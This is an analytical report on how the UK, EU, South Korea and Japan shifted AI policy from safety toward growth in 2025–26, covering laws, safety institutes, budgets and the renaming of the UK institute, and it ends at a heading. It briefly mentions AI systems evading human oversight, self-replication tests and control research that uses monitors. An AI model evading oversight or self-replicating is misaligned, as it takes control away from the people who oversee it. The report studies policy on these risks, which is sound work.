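# Rhetoric and substance in the turn from AI safety to growth in the UK, the EU, South Korea and Japan

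## What the four governments had committed to by the end of 2024

AI safety policy is what governments do about the serious harm that advanced AI could cause, such as by helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or by escaping human control. Governments had written about AI ethics for years, but AI safety got its own summits, institutes and budgets only in 2023, after ChatGPT gave the public access to a capable general model. Most of the effort focused on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, which a handful of companies make.

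From early 2025 the UK, the EU, South Korea and Japan began to speak of AI mainly in terms of growth, adoption and lighter regulation. How far their policies changed with their language can be measured against what each government had enacted, promised or funded by 31 December 2024. Those commitments were more modest than the speeches of the time suggest. Only the EU had a general AI law in force, and the law's duties did not yet bind any company. South Korea's parliament had passed an AI law only days earlier. The UK had a capable AI safety institute and had promised legislation, while Japan had a small AI safety institute and voluntary guidelines.

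### The United Kingdom

The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The declaration created no legal duties. A second agreement at the summit had more practical effect. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The companies took part voluntarily, but the agreement gave governments a route to pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it.

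On the second day of the summit the government opened the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called the first of its kind in the world. (It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; "UK AISI" covers both.) The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that ministers had set up earlier in 2023 under the investor Ian Hogarth, with an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The £100 million often described as the institute's founding budget was therefore money the government had already announced for the taskforce.

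In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), UK ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. They gave no annual figure. Ministers also said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. It had no legal power to demand access to a model.

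The UK did build expertise quickly. Hogarth recalled finding a single AI researcher in the responsible department in June 2023. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year; in May it had just over 30. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the institute also had a grants scheme for outside research, with £8.5 million earmarked, including £4 million for a first round of about 20 projects. In November 2024, on the institute's first anniversary, *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that it had evaluated 16 models. That figure doesn't show how many models were tested before release, because the institute also tested models already open to the public and *Our First Year* gave no breakdown.

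While in opposition, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of its election manifesto. After taking office in July 2024, it restated the promise several times, with changes in wording.

The UK government's first restatement, in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), was the weakest. In this legislative programme of 17 July, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The published text gives the titles of dozens of planned bills in brackets, but the sentence on AI has none. Two weeks later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister in the technology department, told the House of Lords that the law would place targeted requirements on a few companies and put the institute on a statutory footing, with a permanent remit (Parallel Parliament, 2024). She said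 a public consultation would come first.

In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the government would legislate in 2025, Tech Monitor reported. It would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and move the institute out of his department to arm's length. On 21 November a minister again told the Lords that the government was committed to "new, binding requirements" (*Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Parallel Parliament, 2024). In early December, however, Kyle told lawmakers that the law would set no stricter conditions on developers' safety testing than the voluntary framework did, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law, tech minister says*.

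These statements are compatible, but together they describe a fairly limited law. It would have prevented companies from withdrawing from testing, which matters a good deal if relations sour, but it would not have required them to accept more testing than they had already agreed to. By the end of the year the government had published neither the consultation nor a draft bill, so the British baseline on legislation is a repeated promise with a date but no published text.

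### The European Union

The EU had gone much further. The European Commission, its executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states.

Entry into force did not mean that companies had to do anything yet. Each group of duties in the Act has its own date of application, the day on which it begins to bind, and the earliest was 2 February 2025. The Act sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) puts most systems, such as spam filters, in a minimal-risk group with no duties at all. The other groups, with the dates in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, which reproduces the Act's original calendar, are these:

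| Group | What it covers | Main consequence | Original date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Uses such as social scoring of citizens | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | Models that can do many different tasks and go into many products | Documentation and copyright duties; extra safety duties for the most capable | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | Hiring, credit and other sensitive uses | Risk controls, good data, human oversight | 2 August 2026 |
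| Transparency duties | Chatbots and AI-generated content | Telling users, labelling content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Medical devices, machinery and the like | Same as for other high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems take up two rows because the law classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. It lists sensitive uses, and under Article 6(1) it also covers AI in products that already need safety approval under older EU laws. Lawmakers gave the manufacturers of those products an extra year to comply.

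The Act's rules on general-purpose models come closest to the concerns of Bletchley. Providers generally have to prepare technical documentation, and the annexes listed in EU-OSHA (2024) distinguish the general file from the information owed to firms that build the model into their own systems. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both, unless the model belongs to a smaller class of more capable models, those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic involved. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. None of the other three governments had similar requirements in law.

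Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models would have duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for any breach. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which the chapters on general-purpose models and on penalties both applied. But Article 113 makes an exception for Article 101, which contains the fines for these providers, so that article fell under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. This grace period was part of the law as first enacted, so it should not be counted as a later retreat.

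Companies that broke the AI Act's rules faced penalties of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover for a banned use and up to 3% for most other breaches, according to Portugal Global's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*. Enforcement fell mostly to national authorities, which member states had until August 2025 to name, but the AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, supervised general-purpose models. Bird & Bird's *Countdown to compliance as EU AI Act set to enter into force* (2024) dates the office's establishment to 16 June 2024. The Commission also expected to finish a code of practice by April 2025 explaining how providers of general-purpose models could comply. An amending regulation of 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, has since moved some of the Act's dates.

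### South Korea

South Korea entered the field by co-hosting the second AI safety summit with the UK in Seoul in May 2024. The summit's main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind, undertook to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. RPC's *The UK's new AI Bill* singles out the commitment on severe risks, under which each company was to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below them. No government could penalise a company that broke these commitments.

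Governments made a parallel statement. According to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards. They named helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight. Work to turn this agreement into specific thresholds was still under way in November.

The other idea circulating at Seoul was a network of public testing bodies. The British institute wanted one so that governments could share methods and companies would not need a separate arrangement with every country. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, begun on American initiative, held its first meeting in November 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten participants, including all four governments: the UK, the EU, South Korea, Japan, the United States, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and Singapore. The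 network was a forum for technical cooperation and had no authority over companies or its members.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body. It was barely a month old at the end of the year, so it had done almost no testing.

South Korea's firmer commitment was the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024. The general law combines support for the AI industry with requirements for some AI systems, including those with "high-impact" uses that can affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its full title refers to both developing AI and building trust. The Act was not due to take effect until 22 January 2026, and much of its practical effect depended on decrees the government had not yet written. It therefore counts as enacted but not yet applied on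 the baseline date.

### Japan

Japan's main contribution before 2025 was diplomatic. As chair of the G7 in May 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which by December had produced a framework that the G7 leaders endorsed. The framework contains guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. In May 2024 Japan added a "friends group" to bring in countries outside the G7.

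At home, Japan followed the British example on a much smaller scale. After an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023, the government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Its tasks were to study standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and to work with its foreign counterparts. In its first year it published a guide for companies on what to evaluate and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

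*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening J-AISI, puts the institute's funding from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget at ¥380 million, or about £1.9 million at the plan's exchange rate. The Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had produced only guidance and could not properly evaluate models itself because it lacked staff and money. That assessment dates from April 2026, but J-AISI is unlikely to have had the capacity sixteen months earlier. If J-AISI later said nothing about frontier testing, that would therefore not be a sign of retreat.

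Japan had no AI statute at the end of 2024. Companies worked under existing laws and voluntary guidelines for business, while a government panel was considering whether to legislate.

### The baseline on 31 December 2024

All four governments already justified their AI policies partly by growth. Labour put its promise of binding rules in the manifesto chapter on economic growth, close to a pledge to remove planning barriers for data centres. The Commission promoted the AI Act as a way to reduce administrative burdens on business as well as to protect rights. South Korea addressed industry and trust in a single act, and Japan's innovation strategy for 2024 placed competitiveness and safety under the same heading. A minister who praised AI-led growth in 2025 was therefore not necessarily changing the government's position.

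The British £100 million was an initial investment in a new body, whereas the Japanese ¥380 million came from one supplementary budget. The sums show a large difference in ambition, but they can't be used to compare annual spending.

| | Law | Promise | Institution | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | No general AI law | Binding rules for the few leading developers, with legislation in 2025; a statutory footing for UK AISI | UK AISI, from November 2023; voluntary access to models | Initial £100 million, first given to the taskforce; yearly funding to 2030, with a condition |
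| **EU** | AI Act in force from 1 August 2024; first duties due on 2 February 2025 | Full application by August 2027; code of practice by April 2025 | AI Office, with enforcement powers to come | Commission's own budget |
| **South Korea** | AI Basic Act, passed on 26 December 2024; effective 22 January 2026 | Decrees to fill in the Act | Safety institute, from November 2024 | State research funding |
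| **Japan** | No AI statute | Voluntary G7 principles and code of conduct; legislation under study | J-AISI, from February 2024; mainly guidance | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |

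## How to tell a change of policy from a change of language

A speech about growth shows how a government wants people to see its AI policy. It is weak evidence of what has happened to a law, a budget or a testing programme, and each of those needs its own check. The check has five steps:

1. Fix the baseline: what the government had enacted, promised or funded by 31 December 2024.
2. Record the later statement, with its speaker and date.
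3. Find the legal text, budget line, headcount or published test that matches it.
4. Date that evidence, because a law passed in one year may bind only in the next.
5. Compare it with what the baseline implied for that date.

The last step is the easiest to skip, and it often changes the answer. For example, the baseline already included a year in which providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act but faced no fines. UK ministers had promised only to keep the AI Safety Institute's funding at its 2024–25 level, so a flat budget would keep their promise.

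### Four measures

Binding rules are the legal duties on companies. Enforcement covers the penalties for breaching those duties and the legal powers of the authorities in charge. Resources are the annual funding and technical staff of the public bodies that study AI risk. Evaluation practice is what those bodies test and whether they get access to models before release.

| Measure | Cut | Delayed | Unchanged | Increased |
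|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | Lawmakers repeal or narrow a duty | They move its date of application back | The duty binds from the date first set | New duties, or more companies under them |
| **Enforcement** | Lower penalties, or an authority loses a power | A penalty or power starts later than the law first said | It starts on time, even if the original law had a grace period | Higher penalties or a new statutory power |
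| **Resources** | Lower annual budget or fewer technical staff | Money promised for one year arrives in a later one | About the same, or as promised | Higher annual budget or more technical staff |
| **Evaluation practice** | A body stops testing, drops a subject or loses access | A test or report misses its announced date | Same subjects, same access | More subjects or models, or earlier access |

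Promises don't fit this table, so they need a separate record. A promise is late once its date has passed, and dropped once the government withdraws it or stops planning for it. The British bill on frontier AI, which Peter Kyle promised for 2025, was late by 1 January 2026.

Evaluation practice is the hardest of the four to measure from outside. Britain's AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it kept its methods confidential and would publish only a selection of its results. The absence of a report therefore doesn't prove that no test took place, and a fall in published results doesn't show that AISI is testing less unless the institute or a company confirms it.

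### Three readings of the turn

Some of those involved say that little changed except the words. The clearest examples are in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 press release that announced the AI Security Institute's new name. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. They were defending their own institute and made no claim about other governments.

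Still, the argument extends to the others. Growth was a standard aim of AI policy long before the turn. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), a comparison of national AI strategies, found that 95% of them listed economic competitiveness as an objective and 45% listed national security. Ministers may simply have stressed the part of their policy that a new American administration wanted to hear about, while officials kept applying the laws and spending the budgets already in place.

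In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Jakub Kraus (2025) argues that the change was real and that the British renaming was more than a "surface-level brand makeover", partly because the same shift appeared in so many places. The G7's 2023 code of conduct covered tests for biological threats, but its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity didn't mention such threats. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, the UK kept postponing its bill, and NATO accepted more risk to adopt AI faster. Kraus attributes the shift to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing evidence that AI is useful. American pressure can't be the whole explanation, because France was already resisting EU rules on general-purpose models in late 2023. Kraus concedes that testing and scientific cooperation continued, but says such examples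 are increasingly the exception.

Bieker and Nolan (2026) make a similar case about the EU in *European AI FOMO*, arguing that fear of missing out on AI has moved the Commission away from its role as a global rule-setter with fundamental rights at the centre. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, identifies a common direction in the renamed institutes and the summit titles, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Its claim is more careful than Kraus's, because it accepts that each change had its own cause and concludes only that checking for catastrophic risk before release is no longer the dominant public frame.

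Kraus counts the South Korean and Japanese AI laws among the signs of retreat, but neither law is a retreat from earlier policy. South Korea's parliament had passed its act by the end of 2024, and Japan had no earlier AI law to weaken. Both laws may well be light, but that is a separate criticism from saying that they mark a retreat.

Other critics argue that governments kept the safety work that concerns national security and dropped the rest. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains why the choice of word might matter. Security usually implies an attacker, while safety also covers systems that fail without one. A government that looks only for terrorists, hackers and fraudsters could miss an AI system that malfunctions while running an electricity grid. The center compared this to worrying about who is flying an aircraft but not whether the aircraft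 is sound. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, worried that, as part of the same change, the British institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory would turn attention to military uses of frontier AI, which carry their own security risks.

Researchers call this kind of shift securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 American speeches and statements. It defines securitisation as framing AI as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. Such treatment can mean more money and closer access to companies, so if this reading is right, some budgets should grow.

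| Measure | Mostly talk | Real retreat | Narrowed to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | Enacted duties apply on time | Governments repeal, weaken or postpone duties and drop promised bills | Rules on severe risks survive; rules on discrimination and consumer harm weaken |
| **Enforcement** | Powers and fines start as planned | Lower fines, later powers | Authorities concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
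| **Resources** | Budgets and staff hold steady or grow | Budgets and staff shrink | Money holds or grows, but moves to security work |
| **Evaluation practice** | Testing goes on across the same subjects | Fewer tests, less access | Security tests go on; work on bias and social harm stops |

A growing budget fits both the first and the last column, so what the money pays for is more informative than the total. The four governments started from very different positions, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

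### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat a missed promise like a repealed law. Kraus lists the withdrawn liability directive alongside the delayed British bill, but neither had ever bound a company. The Commission withdrew a formal proposal with a published text, while the British delay left a promise unmet. Postponing part of the AI Act is legally more serious than either, because it changes duties already enacted.

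Announcements can also be mistaken for spending. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for AI. *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*, by the European think tank Open Future, describes the announcement as repackaging that also gave private investors influence over EU policy. Open Future still sees some meaning in such reallocations, which show that the Commission now sees AI more as something to roll out than something to study. But a headline total can't be compared with an institute's annual budget.

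The budget of Japan's AI safety institute can also be misread, though this is a smaller problem. The institute got its baseline funding from a supplementary budget, which a government adds during the year. A smaller amount in the next regular budget doesn't by itself show a cut, and a second supplement doesn't make the funding permanent.

Staff figures need similar care, because comparing total headcount in one year with technical headcount in another can suggest growth or a cut that never happened. UK AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the comparable figure for May 2024 is its count of just over 30 technical researchers.

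The last confusion is between delaying fines and delaying the duty itself. A company that ignores a duty during a grace period on fines is breaking the law, even though the authority can't fine it yet. If lawmakers instead postpone the duty, the company can legally do nothing until the new date.

### What studies of the wording can show

Several researchers have tried to measure the shift by counting words. Kraus found that "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement. Anda Bologa, in CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*, reported that the declaration of the 2026 summit in New Delhi uses neither "risk" nor "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses both repeatedly. Some 91 countries, including the UK, endorsed the Delhi text.

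These counts are good evidence about diplomacy but weak evidence about law. The Bletchley Declaration emphasised risk but created no legal duties, and the EU endorsed the Delhi declaration while the AI Act remained law.

Larger studies have other limits. For *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani collected over 500 documents from the EU's legal database, dated January 2018 to 9 April 2025. Each contained at least one of 15 phrases, such as "trustworthy AI" or "safe AI". "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 documents, peaking in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. Only about 15–20% of those documents fell into the study's binding category. "Safe AI" appeared in a small number of documents every year from 2019.

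Deoda and Natani probably understate the gap between talk and law, because they class proposals for directives as binding. The liability directive, which the Commission proposed and then withdrew, would count as law by that rule. Their sample also ends two months after the Paris summit, too early to capture much of the turn.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) comes closer to contradicting the view that policy has retreated from AI safety. The study used BERTopic, a program that groups passages by subject, and found 100 topics in EU documents from 2018 to 2025. Over time, the documents moved from ethical principles to enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance. However, the early documents were mostly ethics guidelines by an expert group, and the later ones were the AI Act and guidance on applying it. A statute naturally contains more about compliance than an ethics guideline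 does, and that vocabulary remains even if lawmakers postpone half of the statute's duties.

Even a steady count can hide a difference in meaning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared American, EU and Chinese policy texts by measuring which words occur near each other. Its score, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

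NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of text units containing each word, and p(x, y) is the share containing both. A score of 0 means the words overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" scored 0.517 with "health" and 0.319 with "security". It scored only 0.180 with "risk", although the two words appeared together 858 times, because "risk" is so common in these documents that it would often appear near "safety" by chance. According to the study, "safety" in EU law mainly means product safety, as for machinery or medical devices. The word may therefore mean something different in an EU regulation than it does when a British minister uses it.

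An emphasis on security is not necessarily new either. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied discussion of AI risk in EU policy documents and the media around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, AI literacy and unequal access to computing power.

National strategies are also limited as evidence because they often contain ambitions that a government cannot carry out soon. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) makes this point in a study of 13 African countries and the African Union, and adds that public framing "does not necessarily reflect what is implemented in practice". The study did not use automated topic analysis because its collection of official statements was too small and too mixed to give stable results, and a handful of summit declarations has the same problem.

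### A worked example: the renaming of the British institute

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Critics and defenders have both used the change of name as their main evidence, and the institute published enough before and after it to check their claims.

The baseline is the UK government's founding paper of November 2023, which put both safety and security in scope and listed four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; societal impacts; the safety and security of AI systems themselves; and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation and trust in institutions.

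The institute did some of this work. In an experiment AISI described in February 2024, researchers asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. With less affluent parents, it suggested becoming a historian 74% of the time.

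Bias was never a large part of the testing, though. According to techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, the model tests that the institute published in May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The institute also had links to national security before it was renamed. In 2024 AISI's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

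The statement to test is the press release, in which the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's laboratory. Ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement to both houses, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Other parts of the department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle announced no new money for them. He also warned that danger might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them.

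The change drew sharp criticism. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* included a statement that described the change as a "significant narrowing of focus" and raised the question of whether anyone would now deal with harms the government had promised to tackle.

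The matching evidence is AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025. Set against the earlier plans, it gives this result:

| Subject | Plans and work in 2023–24 | Agenda of May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Planned evaluations; some early studies | No programme | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the evaluation priorities | No programme | None |
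| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Core subject | Core subject | Kept |
| Other crime | No separate programme | Own programme, with the Home Office | Added |
| Loss of control | Planned evaluations | Tests of autonomous systems, including 50 tasks on self-replication | Kept and expanded |
| Control and alignment | No separate area among the evaluation priorities | Two research programmes | Expanded |
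| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | Own programme | Kept |
| Wider social effects | Part of societal impacts | "Societal resilience", new for 2025 | Refocused |

Control research looks for ways to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to, for instance by having other systems monitor it. Alignment research aims to build systems that don't try to cause harm. Neither fits a purely military or criminal idea of security. The alignment team's stated aim was to keep AI systems honest even as they surpass human abilities. The institute later added the Alignment Project, which funds outside work on what AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls risks from "misaligned AI systems".

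So Kyle was wrong that nothing changed, because bias had been in the remit and the government removed it. The government also disowned freedom of speech, but that had never been on the list of evaluation priorities. The closest items were disinformation and effects on democracy.

The Center for AI Policy, writing on the day of the announcement, feared that the institute would neglect systems that go wrong without an attacker. The agenda published later doesn't support that fear. Rachovitsa (2025) could have consulted the agenda, which appeared six months before she wrote *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She claims that the institute now covers only security risks and has little room for societal resilience or human influence, but both have their own programmes.

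Rachovitsa's argument about vocabulary is better supported. She points out that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and dropped references to "unequal outcomes". The substance of its work also changed. The new programme studies overreliance on AI, unstable markets, job losses and failures in critical infrastructure, which are mostly risks to society as a whole. The career-advice experiment tested whether a model treats some people worse than others, and no programme studies that question any longer.

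The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) conversely describes the renaming as a move to a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. That isn't right either, because the founding paper had already included both.

The renaming changed neither binding rules nor enforcement, two of the four measures. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the institute for its lack of legal powers, but it had none under the old name either. On resources, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, but that doesn't show whether its total budget changed. On evaluation practice, it planned to cut work on bias, continue work on weapons and cyberattacks, and do more on crime and loss of control. This only partly fits the narrowing reading, because the institute gave up a subject outside national security but expanded its work on AI systems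 that might escape human control with no hostile person involved.

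## What the governments said from 2025 to 2026

The UK government had changed its tone before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025. On 13 January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in a speech in east London. He said in the announcement that Britain had to move fast to "win the global race", and in the speech that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it.

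The investor Matt Clifford wrote the plan, and ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations. Most of them concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford wanted publicly owned computing capacity for AI research to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He also wanted every regulator to publish a yearly report on how it had helped AI-driven growth in its sector, which was an unusual request because regulators' main job is to prevent harm.

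But Clifford also recommended that ministers keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, including its model evaluations, so the plan is poor evidence that Britain wanted less testing. The plan was more precise about computing than about the institute. It set out how many times computing capacity should grow and by what year, but gave no funding figure or headcount for the institute.

### The Paris summit

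France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 60 countries signed its declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. South Korea, Japan and the EU signed it, but the UK and the United States did not.

The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, competitive markets, good effects on work, less environmental harm and international cooperation. They mentioned safety as one item in a list, hoping AI would be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. The declaration contains none of the thresholds for severe risks that governments had been working on since Seoul.

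A British government spokesperson said the UK didn't sign the declaration because it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this is a complaint that the declaration contained too little about danger. The missing signature is therefore not evidence that Britain was retreating from safety, and the South Korean, Japanese and European signatures aren't evidence of commitment to it either.

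European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for AI in her speech in Paris, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. She promised to "cut red tape", but she also defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for the whole EU market, in place of 27 national ones.

### Growth plans in Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

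On 9 April 2025, the Commission turned the speech into a programme, the AI Continent Action Plan. Japan's Cabinet Office, which tracks foreign AI policy, summarised the plan's five parts as computing and data infrastructure, access to high-quality data, innovation and adoption in strategic sectors, AI skills, and easier compliance with simpler rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in the announcement that the global race for AI was "far from over". The Commission aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

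The Commission's case for simplification in its April plan was fairly narrow. It argued that the AI Act would succeed only if companies could apply it, and that small companies needed the most help. It promised a service desk to answer questions about the Act and asked businesses where uncertainty about the rules was holding them back. The plan did not remove any of the Act's duties or change its deadlines. The Commission's proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems came later, in November.

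In his budget speech to the National Assembly on 4 November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung, who had taken office in June, repeated South Korea's slogan that it would become one of the world's top three AI powers. He proposed ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026, more than three times the 2025 amount. Only the larger budget was new, as the top-three goal predated the turn to growth. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, had set it in September 2024, when he launched the National AI Committee, and had given 2027 as the target year.

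Lee's government renamed Yoon's committee the National AI Strategy Committee in 2025. According to Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the new name moved the focus of the law's main oversight body from oversight to economic growth. This overstates the change, because the committee had the top-three goal from its first day.

Min has stronger evidence in the science ministry's papers on the draft decree for the AI Basic Act, which the ministry presented on 8 September 2025. Officials wrote that a planned grace period on fines would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Few officials in any of the four governments described their own policy so bluntly. The phrase overstates the legal effect, because the duties would still be binding, but it was a clear signal to companies.

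Lee spoke of AI's risks as well as growth. When he chaired a debate on AI at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, he borrowed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub that may one day turn on the people raising it.

Japan's cabinet adopted the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December. In the provisional English translation, the aim is for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Japanese wording is more exact and means the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. Here too the idea predated the plan, as the governing party had put "the world's most AI-friendly country" in the title of its 2024 white paper on AI.

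Japan's cabinet began by noting that few Japanese people used AI in daily life or at work, and that investment lagged behind that of some smaller economies. To remedy this, it proposed a "strategic offensive" built on trustworthy AI, using the country's industrial data and broad manufacturing base. It listed many risks, from discrimination and disinformation to crime and cyberattacks. The reason it gave for addressing them was that public anxiety was keeping people from trying AI.

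The Japanese government's statements are hard to sort into growth or safety because they present safety as a condition of growth. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft for strengthening J-AISI goes furthest, giving the safety institute, on paper at least, the same goal as Japan's industrial policy. It defines the institute's purpose as having the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and thereby making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

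### Takaichi's instructions of 19 December 2025

Four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave six instructions to the government's AI headquarters, which she chairs and to which every minister belongs. The Cabinet Office's draft reproduces them in extracts. Five are mostly about building, using or promoting AI:

- More than 100,000 government employees were to have access to Gennai, the government's own AI platform, from May 2026.
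- The economy minister was to support a Japanese general-purpose foundation model for robots and other machines.
- Ministries were to spread AI services to regions and small companies, drawing on more than ¥400 billion of measures in the latest economic package.
- Japan was to host an AI summit as early as possible.
- The state would put more than ¥1 trillion into AI "for the time being", or about £5 billion at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, and add new tax breaks for investment.

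Takaichi's second instruction was to strengthen J-AISI drastically. She said anxiety about AI safety was growing, and told two ministers to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from universities. She wanted an institute of 200 staff "on a par with" Britain's. J-AISI had about 30 at the time.

An increase of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that growth had simply replaced safety in official thinking. It came from Prime Minister Takaichi, who in the same meeting called AI directly relevant to industrial competitiveness and national security. But she gave no date for reaching 200 people. The Basic Plan, adopted that same week, called for J-AISI to expand "immediately" to about twice its size, which would mean about 60 people, with the British institute as the benchmark. The Cabinet Office's draft roadmap then raises the number to 100 by fiscal 2028, half of Takaichi's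 figure.

The figure of 200 staff for J-AISI is therefore an aspiration rather than a plan. The Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people at UK AISI but classed only 90 of them as specialists, so J-AISI could match that total and still have far less technical capacity.

### The British return to safety

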